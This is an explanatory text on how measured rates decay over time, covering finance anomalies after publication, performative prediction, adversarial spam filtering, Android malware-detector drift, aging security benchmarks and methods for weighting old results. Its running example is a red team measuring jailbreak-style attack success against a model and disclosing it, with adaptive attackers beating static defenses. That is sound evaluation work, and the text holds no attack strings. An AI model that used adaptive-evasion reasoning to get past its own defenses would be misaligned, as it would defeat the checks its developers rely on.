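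In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) replicated 72 strategies to find out what predicts which ones fade most. They measured the decline in each strategy's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk). The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with newer strategies fading more. That fits both accounts, since later researchers had searched harder for patterns and later traders may have reacted faster. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy explained almost nothing more. This is evidence that initial error helps explain why some strategies fade more than others, even if it accounts for a small part of the average decline.

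### A general decline in returns

Returns might also have fallen without the papers, because computers made trading cheaper and faster. Chen and colleagues tested whether published research lasts better than a blind search. They took 29,000 simple accounting ratios and selected those with a t-statistic above 2 in each original sample period. These ratios later kept 51% of their returns, almost the same as the published predictors' 53%. If publication caused most of the decay, the ratios found by computer search should have kept more. But many of them resembled published predictors, so traders who acted on the papers may have affected their returns too.

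The calendar period seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general drop in returns after 2004, the estimated decline at the end of the original sample went from 42% to about zero for most predictors. McLean and Pontiff had instead removed each month's average return across all predictors and had still found a 53% decline after publication. The effect of publication is hard to separate from the general drop because the median publication year in their sample was 2001, shortly before the drop.

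Evidence from outside the United States, where electronic trading also spread, counts against the idea that technology alone made these patterns fade. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Worldwide Attenuated in the Recent Era* (2018) studied four well-known patterns in 21 developed markets and found that earlier American evidence linking easier trading to lower returns was not fully robust.

Whatever the cause, little is left for large investors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, compared about 200 published predictors before and after the end of 2005:

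| Median monthly return | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| About 3,000 largest stocks | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Returns held up best in the small stocks that cost the most to trade, as the $103 example would predict. Chen and Welch estimate that even modest trading costs would be about 0.20% a month for a typical predictor, more than the remaining return in either group. They conclude that the patterns were real and that traders have largely removed them. But because they split the data by calendar date, we can't tell from their figures how much of the trading the papers prompted.

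The predictors that did best in the past are no longer a useful guide either. Among the larger stocks after 2005, the variance of the t-statistics was 1.09, and by the formula above only about 8% of that variance is real. The best predictor earned 0.66% a month, which shrinks to about 0.06% after the correction.

Recent work is more cautious about inferring why a strategy's returns fall. An earlier draft of *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) fitted a curve to the decline in trading strategies' returns and interpreted departures from it as crowding, meaning too many investors in the same trade. The revised version states that changes in risk, costs or the sample, or chance, can produce similar curves. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* tested for crowding directly and found that returns did not fall more, on average, for strategies launched alongside many competitors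 than for others.

Together, the studies suggest that the original patterns were mostly real and that later trading removed much of them. They do not show how much of that trading was a response to published research.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The economist Robert Lucas described a similar problem for governments in 1976. The Lucas critique holds that a relation estimated under one policy may shift when the policy changes, because people adjust their expectations. Suppose unemployment equals 5% minus half of any inflation above what people expect. While people expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 4%. A government that sees this in the record might aim for 4% inflation every year. People would soon expect 4%, and unemployment would return to 5%. The record had accurately shown the effect of inflation that people didn't expect.

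A forecast can have this effect without any change of policy, simply because people read it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a general theory of such cases. Write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone publishes the forecast θ. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast of the outcomes that its own publication brings about:

θ* = the θ that minimizes expected error on outcomes drawn from D(θ*)

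McLean and Pontiff's averages can supply the numbers for an example. Suppose a strategy would earn 7.4% a year if nobody published anything, and that each percentage point of published return attracts enough trading to remove 0.32 points. Publishing the original 10% then produces an actual return of 7.4 − 0.32 × 10 = 4.2%. A researcher who publishes the corrected figure of 4.2% attracts less trading, and the strategy earns 6.1%. Publishing 6.1% produces 5.5%, and further corrections settle at about 5.6%. That is the stable point, because 7.4 − 0.32 × 5.6 is again about 5.6. (The example assumes that traders respond only to the latest figure. Real traders would also remember the earlier ones.)

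Repeatedly correcting a published forecast doesn't always bring it to a stable value. Suppose each percentage point of forecast return lowered the actual return by 1.5 points, and the stable forecast was just under 3%. A researcher who first published 4%, then republished each observed return as the new forecast, would see returns of 1.4%, 5.3% and −0.55%, in widening swings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition under which retraining converges. For a forecast that minimizes squared error, as here, outcomes must move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast.

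A forecast is stable if publishing it does not make it wrong, but a stable forecast can still be a bad choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable forecast has the highest expected loss of any option, once people's reactions are counted.

### Using the gap before disclosure

Other fields can borrow the three-period design to tell a record that has gone out of date from one that was wrong from the start. It requires measuring the same quantity in the data that produced the finding (A), in fresh data collected before anyone outside the team learns of the finding (B), and in data collected after disclosure (C). The drop from A to B estimates the initial error, and the drop from B to C estimates adaptation.

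The finance studies also show why a comparison group is useful. Without one, a general decline after disclosure looks like adaptation. Suppose a red team tries 20 phrasings of an attack and picks the best, which succeeded 8% of the time. In a fresh test, it succeeds 5% of the time. The team then tells the developer about it, and six months later it succeeds 2% of the time. Over the same six months, a similar phrasing that the team kept secret falls from 5% to 4%. The first test therefore overstated the chosen phrasing's success rate by 3 points. Of the later 3-point drop, 1 point was a general decline and 2 points were the developer's response to the disclosure.

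The team needs about 590 attempts at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2%. It needs about 3,000 attempts in each of the four measurements to detect the 2-point difference between the disclosed and secret phrasings.

The team should fix its test method before measuring B, and choose at random which findings to keep secret. It should also log who learned of each finding and when, because an early leak would make adaptation look like error in the original finding, as may have happened in McLean and Pontiff's middle period. A fix for the disclosed attack may also block the secret one, which would make the developer's response look smaller than it was. Each secret finding leaves a known weakness open, so the team has to weigh the value of a longer comparison against the harm the delay could cause.

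## Computer security: attackers who adapt to the defense

Spammers and malware (malicious software) writers change their methods on purpose to get past a defense, whereas traders weaken a price pattern as a side effect of profiting from it.

### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game. The defender trains a filter on past mail. The spammer studies the filter and alters messages to get past it, and the model penalizes the spammer for each change. The defender then refits the filter to account for the changes.

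The filter scores each message by adding up the evidence from its words:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ records whether word i appears in the message. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.

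In the simplest version of the experiment, a delivered message added 20 to the spammer's payoff and each added word subtracted 1. If a message scores 3 points above the threshold and each innocent word lowers the score by 0.5, six added words get it through, for a net gain of 14. A message 12 points above the threshold would need 24 words, which would reduce the payoff by more than delivery adds, so the spammer doesn't change it.

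To refit the filter, the defender works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into each message x′ that might arrive, and adds up their probabilities:

P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list:

| | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
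|---|---|---|
| Original filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Original filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Refitted filter, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

The spammer's success rate rose from 20% to 100% when the spammer added words to evade the filter, then fell to 19% after the filter was refitted. The 20% figure was accurate for spammers who ignored the filter, but it did not show how well a spammer who adapted would do. Refitting worked less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones. In that case, the original filter missed 408 messages and the refitted one missed 164.

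The 93 misses also come from a spammer who is still responding to the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the defender's results kept alternating between two levels. The words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam, and a later filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again.

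The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter exactly. A spammer who knew less would probably not have reached 100%. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to get past it.

Dalvi and colleagues also explain that methods for ordinary drift are not enough here, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the filter. To imitate ordinary drift, the researchers trained filters on the linguistics mail and tested them on a separate collection, whose legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. The change of subject did far less damage than a spammer responding to the filter.

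### What an attack log leaves out

An attack log records what attackers did against the old defense, and it tends to overrepresent the attacks that defense was good at catching. Suppose attackers make 900 attempts with method A and 100 with method B, and the defense blocks 95% of the A attempts and 20% of the B attempts. The log of blocked attempts lists 855 uses of A and 20 of B, so B makes up about 2% of the log. But B accounts for 80 of the 125 successful attacks. If every attacker switches to B, the attack success rate rises from 12.5% to 80%, though the defense has not changed.

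A defender who knows how often the defense catches each method can correct the counts. Dividing the 20 recorded uses of B by its 20% detection rate gives the true figure of 100. But the defender can't get that rate from the log of blocked attempts, and no correction can recover a method that the defense never catches. Blocking also cuts attacks short, so the log may show how an attack began but not what the attacker would have done next.

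For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 64 weeks of files newly submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and checked the results again months later. They identified 6,315 files that no product had flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged on a scan 30 or more days later. A log made on the first day would have listed all of these files as harmless. Malware that no product ever flags still counts as harmless even after the later check.

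A detection program released with the data catches 94.48% of ordinary test malware when set to flag 1% of harmless files. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), it does substantially worse on files that initially escaped detection. Those files come from the same 64 weeks as the rest of the data, so their age does not explain the difference. They may have been designed to escape detection or may just have been unusual.

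People can check only a small part of the new software that arrives. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that the Google Play store receives up to 10,000 apps a day and that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. A log's contents therefore also depend on which cases the reviewers chose to examine.

### Detectors that learned from the future

Researchers can make a detector look better than it is by testing it on the wrong selection of old data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined this problem in detectors of Android malware, some of which had published scores of up to 0.99. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

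F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many of these scores came from shuffled cross-validation. The analyst shuffles all the apps, divides them into ten parts, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, a detector may be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. This matters because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, but in real use a detector has to classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

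Pendlebury and colleagues retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malware. DREBIN checks an app's files for features such as permissions and web addresses, and MaMaDroid analyzes how an app's functions call one another.

| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
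| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

*TESSERACT* sets three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognizing an app's age, for example from a new Android function that did not exist when the malware was written. The test set must also contain about the same share of malware as users encounter. Estimates of that share for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and *TESSERACT* uses 10%.

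The last rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless apps, for a precision of 64% and an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector flags 720 malicious and 5 harmless apps, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

MaMaDroid, an Android malware detector, achieved its published F1 score of 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on older apps and tested it on newer ones, with 90% malware in both sets, it still scored 0.96. A program that labeled every app malicious would have scored 0.95 on the same test.

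Even these stricter tests leave out some difficult cases. The researchers excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the apps in their source collection, because the correct label was unclear. They also included no apps from after 2016, because earlier work had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. Labels are therefore least reliable for the newest part of a malware record, which is the most relevant to current attacks.

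### Area under time

A single F1 score for two years of testing does not show how performance changed. *TESSERACT* therefore calculates a score f for each test period and summarizes the resulting curve by its area under time, or AUT. For N periods of equal length,

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in five successive periods. The averages of neighboring scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35. Their sum is 2.40, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.60. A detector that scored 0.6 in every period would have the same AUT. The first detector is better for someone who can retrain after two periods, and the second is better for someone who can't retrain at all.

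Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid had 0.32, and a neural network that used DREBIN's features had 0.64. Shuffled tests had rated DREBIN and the neural network about equally. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, testing these two detectors over four years with 259,230 apps. The neural network was again slightly ahead after two years, at 0.64 to DREBIN's 0.61, but over the full four years the two were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. Shuffled tests had given them 0.84 and 0.85.

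The decline was also uneven. DREBIN's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months of testing, 0.31 in months 25 to 27, 0.55 in months 43 to 45 and 0.14 in the last three. A detector's age alone would have been a poor guide to how well it worked in a given quarter.

A small amount of new data recovered much of the loss. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN with correct labels for the apps it was least sure about:

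| Apps labeled over two years | DREBIN's AUT |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 |

Labeling the first 1% produced more than half the improvement that labeling everything did. The researchers also tried rejecting individual predictions that no longer fit the training data, a method discussed in the section on statistical tests.

### Recent measurements

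Newer studies confirm that detectors decay, but they disagree about how fast. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. These are the average results for one common type of model, XGBoost, using features from the apps' files:

| Test years | F1 | AUC |
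|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.915 | 0.982 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.394 | 0.846 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.315 | 0.853 |

AUC measures how well the detector ranks malware above harmless apps, without using any particular cutoff. It fell much less than F1 and did not fall further after 2017. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from an outdated cutoff or from changes in the share of malware. Both are easier to fix than a detector that can no longer tell malware from harmless apps. The F1 scores also varied widely within each period, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in 2016–2017.

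Kamol and colleagues also tested a method that picks 400 apps a month for labeling and then retrains. It scored 0.705 in 2018–2025, far better than the detectors left unchanged since 2013 but well below its 0.959 in 2014.

Two 2026 studies tested the same detector, CL-Malware, on apps from 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports an accuracy of 61.50%, down from 92.46% on apps from 2017, while *MARD* (2026) reports 71.43%. Differences in the apps or in how the researchers updated the detector could explain why the two results differ. Each paper introduces its own competing system based on AI agents and reports that it held up much better. If the models behind those agents learned from material published after 2021, testing them on apps from 2017 to 2021 breaks *TESSERACT*'s first rule.

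*MalFlows* (2025) found much slower decay. Several older detectors stayed above 0.9 on every measure for years, and the paper recommends retraining after about four years of use. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences between two Android datasets, even though both covered the same period and followed the accepted sampling rules. A decay rate measured on one collection of apps is therefore a weak basis for a retraining schedule on another.

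### Deliberate evasion and ordinary change

Software changes even when nobody is trying to fool a detector. Developers adopt new libraries, Android adds and removes functions, and malware authors use many of the same tools as everyone else. None of these studies gives a reliable figure for how much of the decay comes from deliberate evasion, and their evidence is mixed.

Most of the errors in the *TESSERACT* experiments were missed malware. Over two years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the same data in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*. DREBIN gives each feature a weight, positive if it suggests malware and negative if it suggests a harmless app. Angioni and colleagues multiplied each feature's weight by the rate at which the feature was becoming more or less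 common in malware. A large negative product means the feature is making malware look more harmless over time.

About 100 of DREBIN's 465,608 features accounted for most of the decline. Some indicated a harmless app but had become more common in malware, and others indicated malware but had become rarer. Angioni and colleagues interpret both trends as malware authors avoiding detection. But the first group includes links to Google, YouTube and Facebook, which an author might add for ordinary reasons, and the second includes code from advertising libraries that may just have become less popular. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established why these features cause the decline.

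Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malware since 2013, especially in how their functions call one another. Developers of harmless apps have little reason to evade a malware detector, so this is good evidence that apps change a lot for ordinary reasons. But a smaller change in malware can cause more errors if it affects the features a detector relies on, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary change caused most of the errors. Kan and colleagues report weaker drift in Windows and PDF malware, whose developers also want to avoid detection. A motive to evade is therefore not enough to predict how fast a detector will decay.

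*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with a track for "natural drift". Competitors train detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organizers rank them by AUT on apps from 2020 to 2022. This tests the effect of time separately from the competition's other tests, but the malware of those years already includes whatever its authors did to evade the detectors then in use.

A comparison like the one between disclosed and secret findings in the previous section could separate the two causes better. Suppose a company builds two detectors that use different features and each catch 90% of current malware. It deploys one and keeps the other private. A year later, the deployed detector catches 60% of new malware and the private one 75%. Ordinary change would explain about 15 points of the deployed detector's decline, and evasion would explain the other 15.

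The company would first have to use older data to check that the two sets of features normally age at the same rate. Any overlap between the sets would lead it to underestimate the effect of evasion. Timing also helps, since a sudden change soon after deployment is more likely to be evasion than a gradual one that began years earlier.

### Why security benchmarks age

Researchers compare AI agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Security benchmarks often test whether an agent can find or exploit known software flaws. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that these benchmarks go out of date as fast as people publish and patch the flaws. They expect this to happen to CyberGym, which has 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and to Cybench, which has 40 hacking challenges.

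Old tasks become easier once their solutions are published, because a newer model may have been trained on those solutions. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks when the benchmark is new. Two years later, public write-ups exist for 40 of the tasks. A new agent solves 90% of those and 30% of the other 60, for a total of 54. It scores 24 points higher but is no better at unfamiliar problems. Shuffled cross-validation has the same error, because in both cases the training data includes information from after the date the test is supposed to represent. Comparing the model's scores on flaws published before and after its training cutoff would help reveal the error.

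Patching makes the tasks less relevant. An agent's ability to exploit a flaw from 2024 is weak evidence of the risk to systems whose owners have fixed it, so a high score can overstate the threat to current systems. The benchmark also contains none of the kinds of flaw that researchers have discovered since then.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say that older datasets for detecting network intrusions were obsolete within two years but stayed in wide use for more than a decade. They date these datasets to the early 1990s, although the study they cite analyzes the KDD Cup 99 dataset. They do not measure how quickly scores on current benchmarks lose their meaning, so they rely on this history and the reasoning above. An old benchmark can still help compare systems over time, and the section on when to test again discusses refreshed benchmarks.

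A benchmark of attacks written without knowledge of a defense can't show how the defense will do against someone who has studied it, even if the benchmark is new. In the spam experiment, the original filter let through 20% of a fixed set of spam and 100% of the spam that the sender had altered in response to the filter. Language-model defenses with low attack success rates on static test sets have also often had higher rates against adaptive attackers. Evaluators should report the static and adaptive rates separately and state how much the adaptive attacker knew about the defense.

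## How much weight to give old results

Anyone who keeps a record of attacks, games or prices has to decide how much weight to give older entries. The red team in the first section made 100 attempts a month for five months, with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes. If it makes an assumption about how the true success rate changed over those months, it can calculate the weights that best balance sampling noise against drift error.

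### Noise against drift

Suppose the team averages the last k months, with m attempts in each, to estimate this month's rate. The mean squared error is the squared gap between the estimate and the true rate, averaged over many imagined repetitions. It has two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance is the sampling noise, about p(1 − p)/(km) for km attempts at a rate near p. The bias is the drift error. If the true rate rises by d each month, the months in the window lag behind the latest one by 0, d, 2d and so on up to (k − 1)d. The average lag is d(k − 1)/2, so

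mean squared error ≈ p(1 − p)/(km) + [d(k − 1)/2]²

If the true monthly rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, then d is one percentage point. The last three months average 4%, while the current rate is 5%, so the bias is one point. The variance of that average is 0.04 × 0.96 / 300 = 0.000128, or 1.28 in squared percentage points. Adding the squared bias gives 2.28, and the square root is a typical error of 1.5 points.

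| Months used | Average true rate | Variance | Bias² | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.75 | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.15 | 0.25 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.84 | 2.25 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.58 | 4.00 | 2.1 points |

A three-month window is best, but only very slightly better than a two-month one. Using all five months is hardly better than using the latest month alone. If the team wants to forecast next month and expects the rise to continue to 6%, every window lags by one more point, and two months is then best, with an error of 2.1 points.

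Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the best window, k, solves k²(k − 1) = 2p(1 − p)/(md²). For long windows, k is roughly the cube root of the right-hand side, so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is about a quarter as long. More testing also shortens the best window, so a team that tests heavily has less use for old results. With 1,000 attempts a month, the error is about 0.7 points for a window of one or two months and 1.1 for three.

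All of this depends on d, which the team's counts are too small to establish. If the true rate had been 3% throughout, using all five months would have been best, with an error of 0.8 percentage points compared with 1.7 for the latest month alone.

### When the rate jumps

Suppose the rate stayed at 1% and then jumped to 5%, perhaps because the developer changed the model. These are the errors for a jump at the start of the fourth month and at the start of the fifth:

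| Months used | Jump in month 4 | Jump in month 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |

The best window now starts at the jump. With a steady rise, including one extra month adds little error, but here each extra month brings in data that are off by four points.

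Results from before the jump still have some value. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived the weights that minimize forecast error when the date and size of the jump are known. Every observation before the jump gets the same low weight, and every observation after it gets the same higher weight. If there are B observations before the jump, and the jump is λ times the noise in one observation, then

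weight after the jump / weight before it = 1 + Bλ²

Suppose each monthly rate has noise of about two points and the rate jumps by four points after the third month. Then λ is 2 and the ratio is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, so each old month gets one-thirteenth the weight of a new one. This reduces the error slightly, from 1.41 points to 1.34, because a small weight w on old data reduces the noise in proportion to w but adds squared bias in proportion to only w². When there are several jumps, the best weights can favor an earlier period over the latest one if its error offsets the error from another period.

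In practice, analysts have to estimate when a jump happened, which the next section covers. Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial economies and found that methods relying on estimated dates did poorly. Weights averaged over many possible dates gave the largest improvement over equal weights.

### Letting the data choose the window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed an adaptive rolling window that needs no estimate of the drift. All the candidate windows end at the present, so the shorter ones contain less drift but more noise. The algorithm has three steps:

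1. For each window k, calculate the average outcome and a noise allowance. The main part of the allowance is s × √(2 log(2/δ)/n), where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes, n is their number and δ is a small chance of error.
2. Compare window k with every shorter window i. If their averages differ by more than the two noise allowances combined, treat the excess as drift. The largest excess is the estimated drift error of window k, and it is zero if there is no excess.
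3. Choose the window with the smallest sum of noise allowance and estimated drift error.

Suppose the red team made 10,000 attempts a month and observed rates of exactly 1% to 5%. With δ at 0.1 and only the main part of the allowance, the calculation in percentage points is:

| Months used | Observed rate | Noise allowance | Estimated drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
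| 2 | 4.5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 1.28 | 1.47 |

The algorithm chooses two months and estimates 4.5%. With so much data, the latest month alone would have been better, but 4.5% is far closer to the truth than the five-month average.

The algorithm would do worse with the team's actual 100 attempts a month. The noise allowance is 5.4 points for the latest month and 1.9 for all five, so a two-point difference between them does not count as drift. The algorithm would therefore keep all five months, for an error of 2.1 points instead of 1.5. It uses old data until new data clearly contradict them, and 100 attempts a month are too few to establish a two-point difference.

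Han and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the method's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best bound any window could have achieved. After a jump, the method does about as well as someone who knew when it happened and used only the data since then. If the rate moves by at most Δ per step, the error grows in proportion to the cube root of Δ, and no method can improve on that order. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent, which would fail if the red team chose each month's attacks based on what had worked the month before.

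The experiments tested a version that chooses among prediction models by comparing them in pairs. One task was to estimate, week by week, what share of machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv were about deep learning. This share drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The other was to predict apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months, where the changes were more abrupt. The researchers compared the adaptive method with fixed windows for choosing the model:

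| Window | Paper topics, excess error (thousandths) | Apartment prices, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the worst results in both tasks but was not the best in either. On paper topics, its excess error was about 40% above that of the best fixed window, but that same window was one of the worst for apartment prices. The researchers left out part of the noise allowance in these experiments, so they tested a less cautious version than the one in the proof.

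*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, extends rolling windows to prediction intervals. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the window with wavelet denoising, which separates noise from changes at different time scales.

Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, set the threshold from the data. They repeatedly draw random samples from a window, with replacement, to measure how much its estimate varies by chance. They keep the longest window whose forecast does not perform clearly worse on any shorter, more recent window. In tests on financial losses, their method and an earlier adaptive one responded faster to the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic than fixed windows did. The new method often beat the earlier one, but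 not in every scenario.

### Exponential forgetting

A window gives a result full weight until the day it drops out. Exponential forgetting instead multiplies the weight by a fixed factor λ in every period, as in the standard formula in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023). For a success rate, with a as the age of each month's results,

estimated rate = Σ λᵃ × successes(a) / Σ λᵃ × attempts(a)

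The effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ) periods, so a factor of 0.9 gives a memory of ten periods.

This weighting suits a rate that follows a random walk, in which each period adds a small random step whose direction does not depend on earlier steps. Pesaran and colleagues show that, with a long record, exponential weights are then almost exactly optimal. If δ is the typical step divided by the noise in one period's result, the best factor is

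λ = 1 + δ²/2 − δ√(1 + δ²/4)

For steps of one point and noise of two points, δ is 0.5 and λ is about 0.61. The red team's monthly results then get weights of 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.14, from newest to oldest, and the estimate is 3.9%.

Exponential weighting does less well after a jump, because smoothly declining weights can't separate the data before the jump from the data after it. Pesaran and colleagues calculated the forecast error for 100 observations with a jump just before the last five. When the jump was twice the noise, discarding everything before it reduced the mean squared forecast error to 26% of the error with equal weights. Exponential weights with a factor of 0.95 reduced it only to 87%. A lower factor would have adapted faster but made the forecasts noisier in quiet periods.

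An analyst can avoid committing to one factor by running several at once. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) did this for French electricity demand in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*. They trained seven forecasting models on data from 2012 to 2018 and left them unchanged. They then added 16 correction rules, 15 with memories from 20 to 5,000 days and one that never discounted old data, and weighted the models and rules by how well each had performed. From January 2019 to January 2021, which included the first COVID-19 lockdown, the combination's error was 34.7% lower than when the same weighting was applied to the seven models alone. Much of that gain may come from correcting the models at all rather than from using many memory lengths, although the method also beat comparable adaptive filters.

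When testing stops, an analyst also needs a rule for how the old estimate should change over time. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes "back-to-prior" forgetting, which gradually moves the estimate back toward the starting assumption. Uncertainty rises to its starting level and stays there, whereas under a pure random walk it would grow without limit.

### Glicko ratings

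Glicko is a rating system for two-player games, used by many online chess sites. Each player has a rating and a ratings deviation, or RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the formula by which the original system of the mid-1990s increases the RD after each rating period:

new RD = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

The constant c sets how fast uncertainty grows. Suppose an established player's RD should rise from 50 to a newcomer's 350 after 100 periods without a game. Then c² = (350² − 50²)/100 = 1,200. The RD rises to 61 after one idle period, 85 after four and 130 after twelve. The rating stays the same, but the next game will change it more. The help page *How do ratings work on Chess.com* explains that the site can't tell whether an absent player has been practicing elsewhere or not playing at all.

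Glicko also assumes that skill follows a random walk. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) derives the added c² from random steps in a player's strength, and *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) notes that a drift rate of zero means fixed skills. Glicko differs from exponential forgetting in how much it reduces the weight of old results. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) describe growing uncertainty as a loss of weight. By their formula, earlier results together keep a fraction 1/(1 + c²/RD²) of their weight. With c² at 1,200, an idle period leaves 68% of the weight for a player with an RD of 50, but 93% for a player with an RD of 130. Exponential forgetting would remove the same fraction for both players.

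Glicko-2, a later version, also tracks how erratic each player's results are and changes the ratings of erratic players faster. Ebtekar and Liu describe how a player could exploit this by losing on purpose to look erratic, then playing at full strength to gain more rating than honest play would have earned. This happened in Pokémon Go, and players exploited a similar rule on TopCoder, a programming contest site. Anyone who weights results by how surprising they are should ask whether the subject gains from producing surprises. Ebtekar and Liu designed a system in which doing worse in a contest can never raise a player's later rating.

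### Power priors

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to add patients from earlier trials to a new one. A power prior is a Bayesian method for doing this, meaning that it starts from a probability distribution over possible rates and updates it with data. It raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable they are at each possible rate) to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ [likelihood of the old data given θ]^a₀ × initial prior(θ)

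The analyst ignores the old data when a₀ = 0 and counts them fully when a₀ = 1. The red team had 10 successes in 400 attempts in its first four months. With a₀ = 0.25, these count as 2.5 successes in 100 attempts.

The basic version assumes one old rate and one current rate, separated by a fixed difference. It makes no use of the order of the old results. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, found a formula for the best power. For a single success rate, N old observations are worth E current ones, where

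1/E = 1/N + 2D

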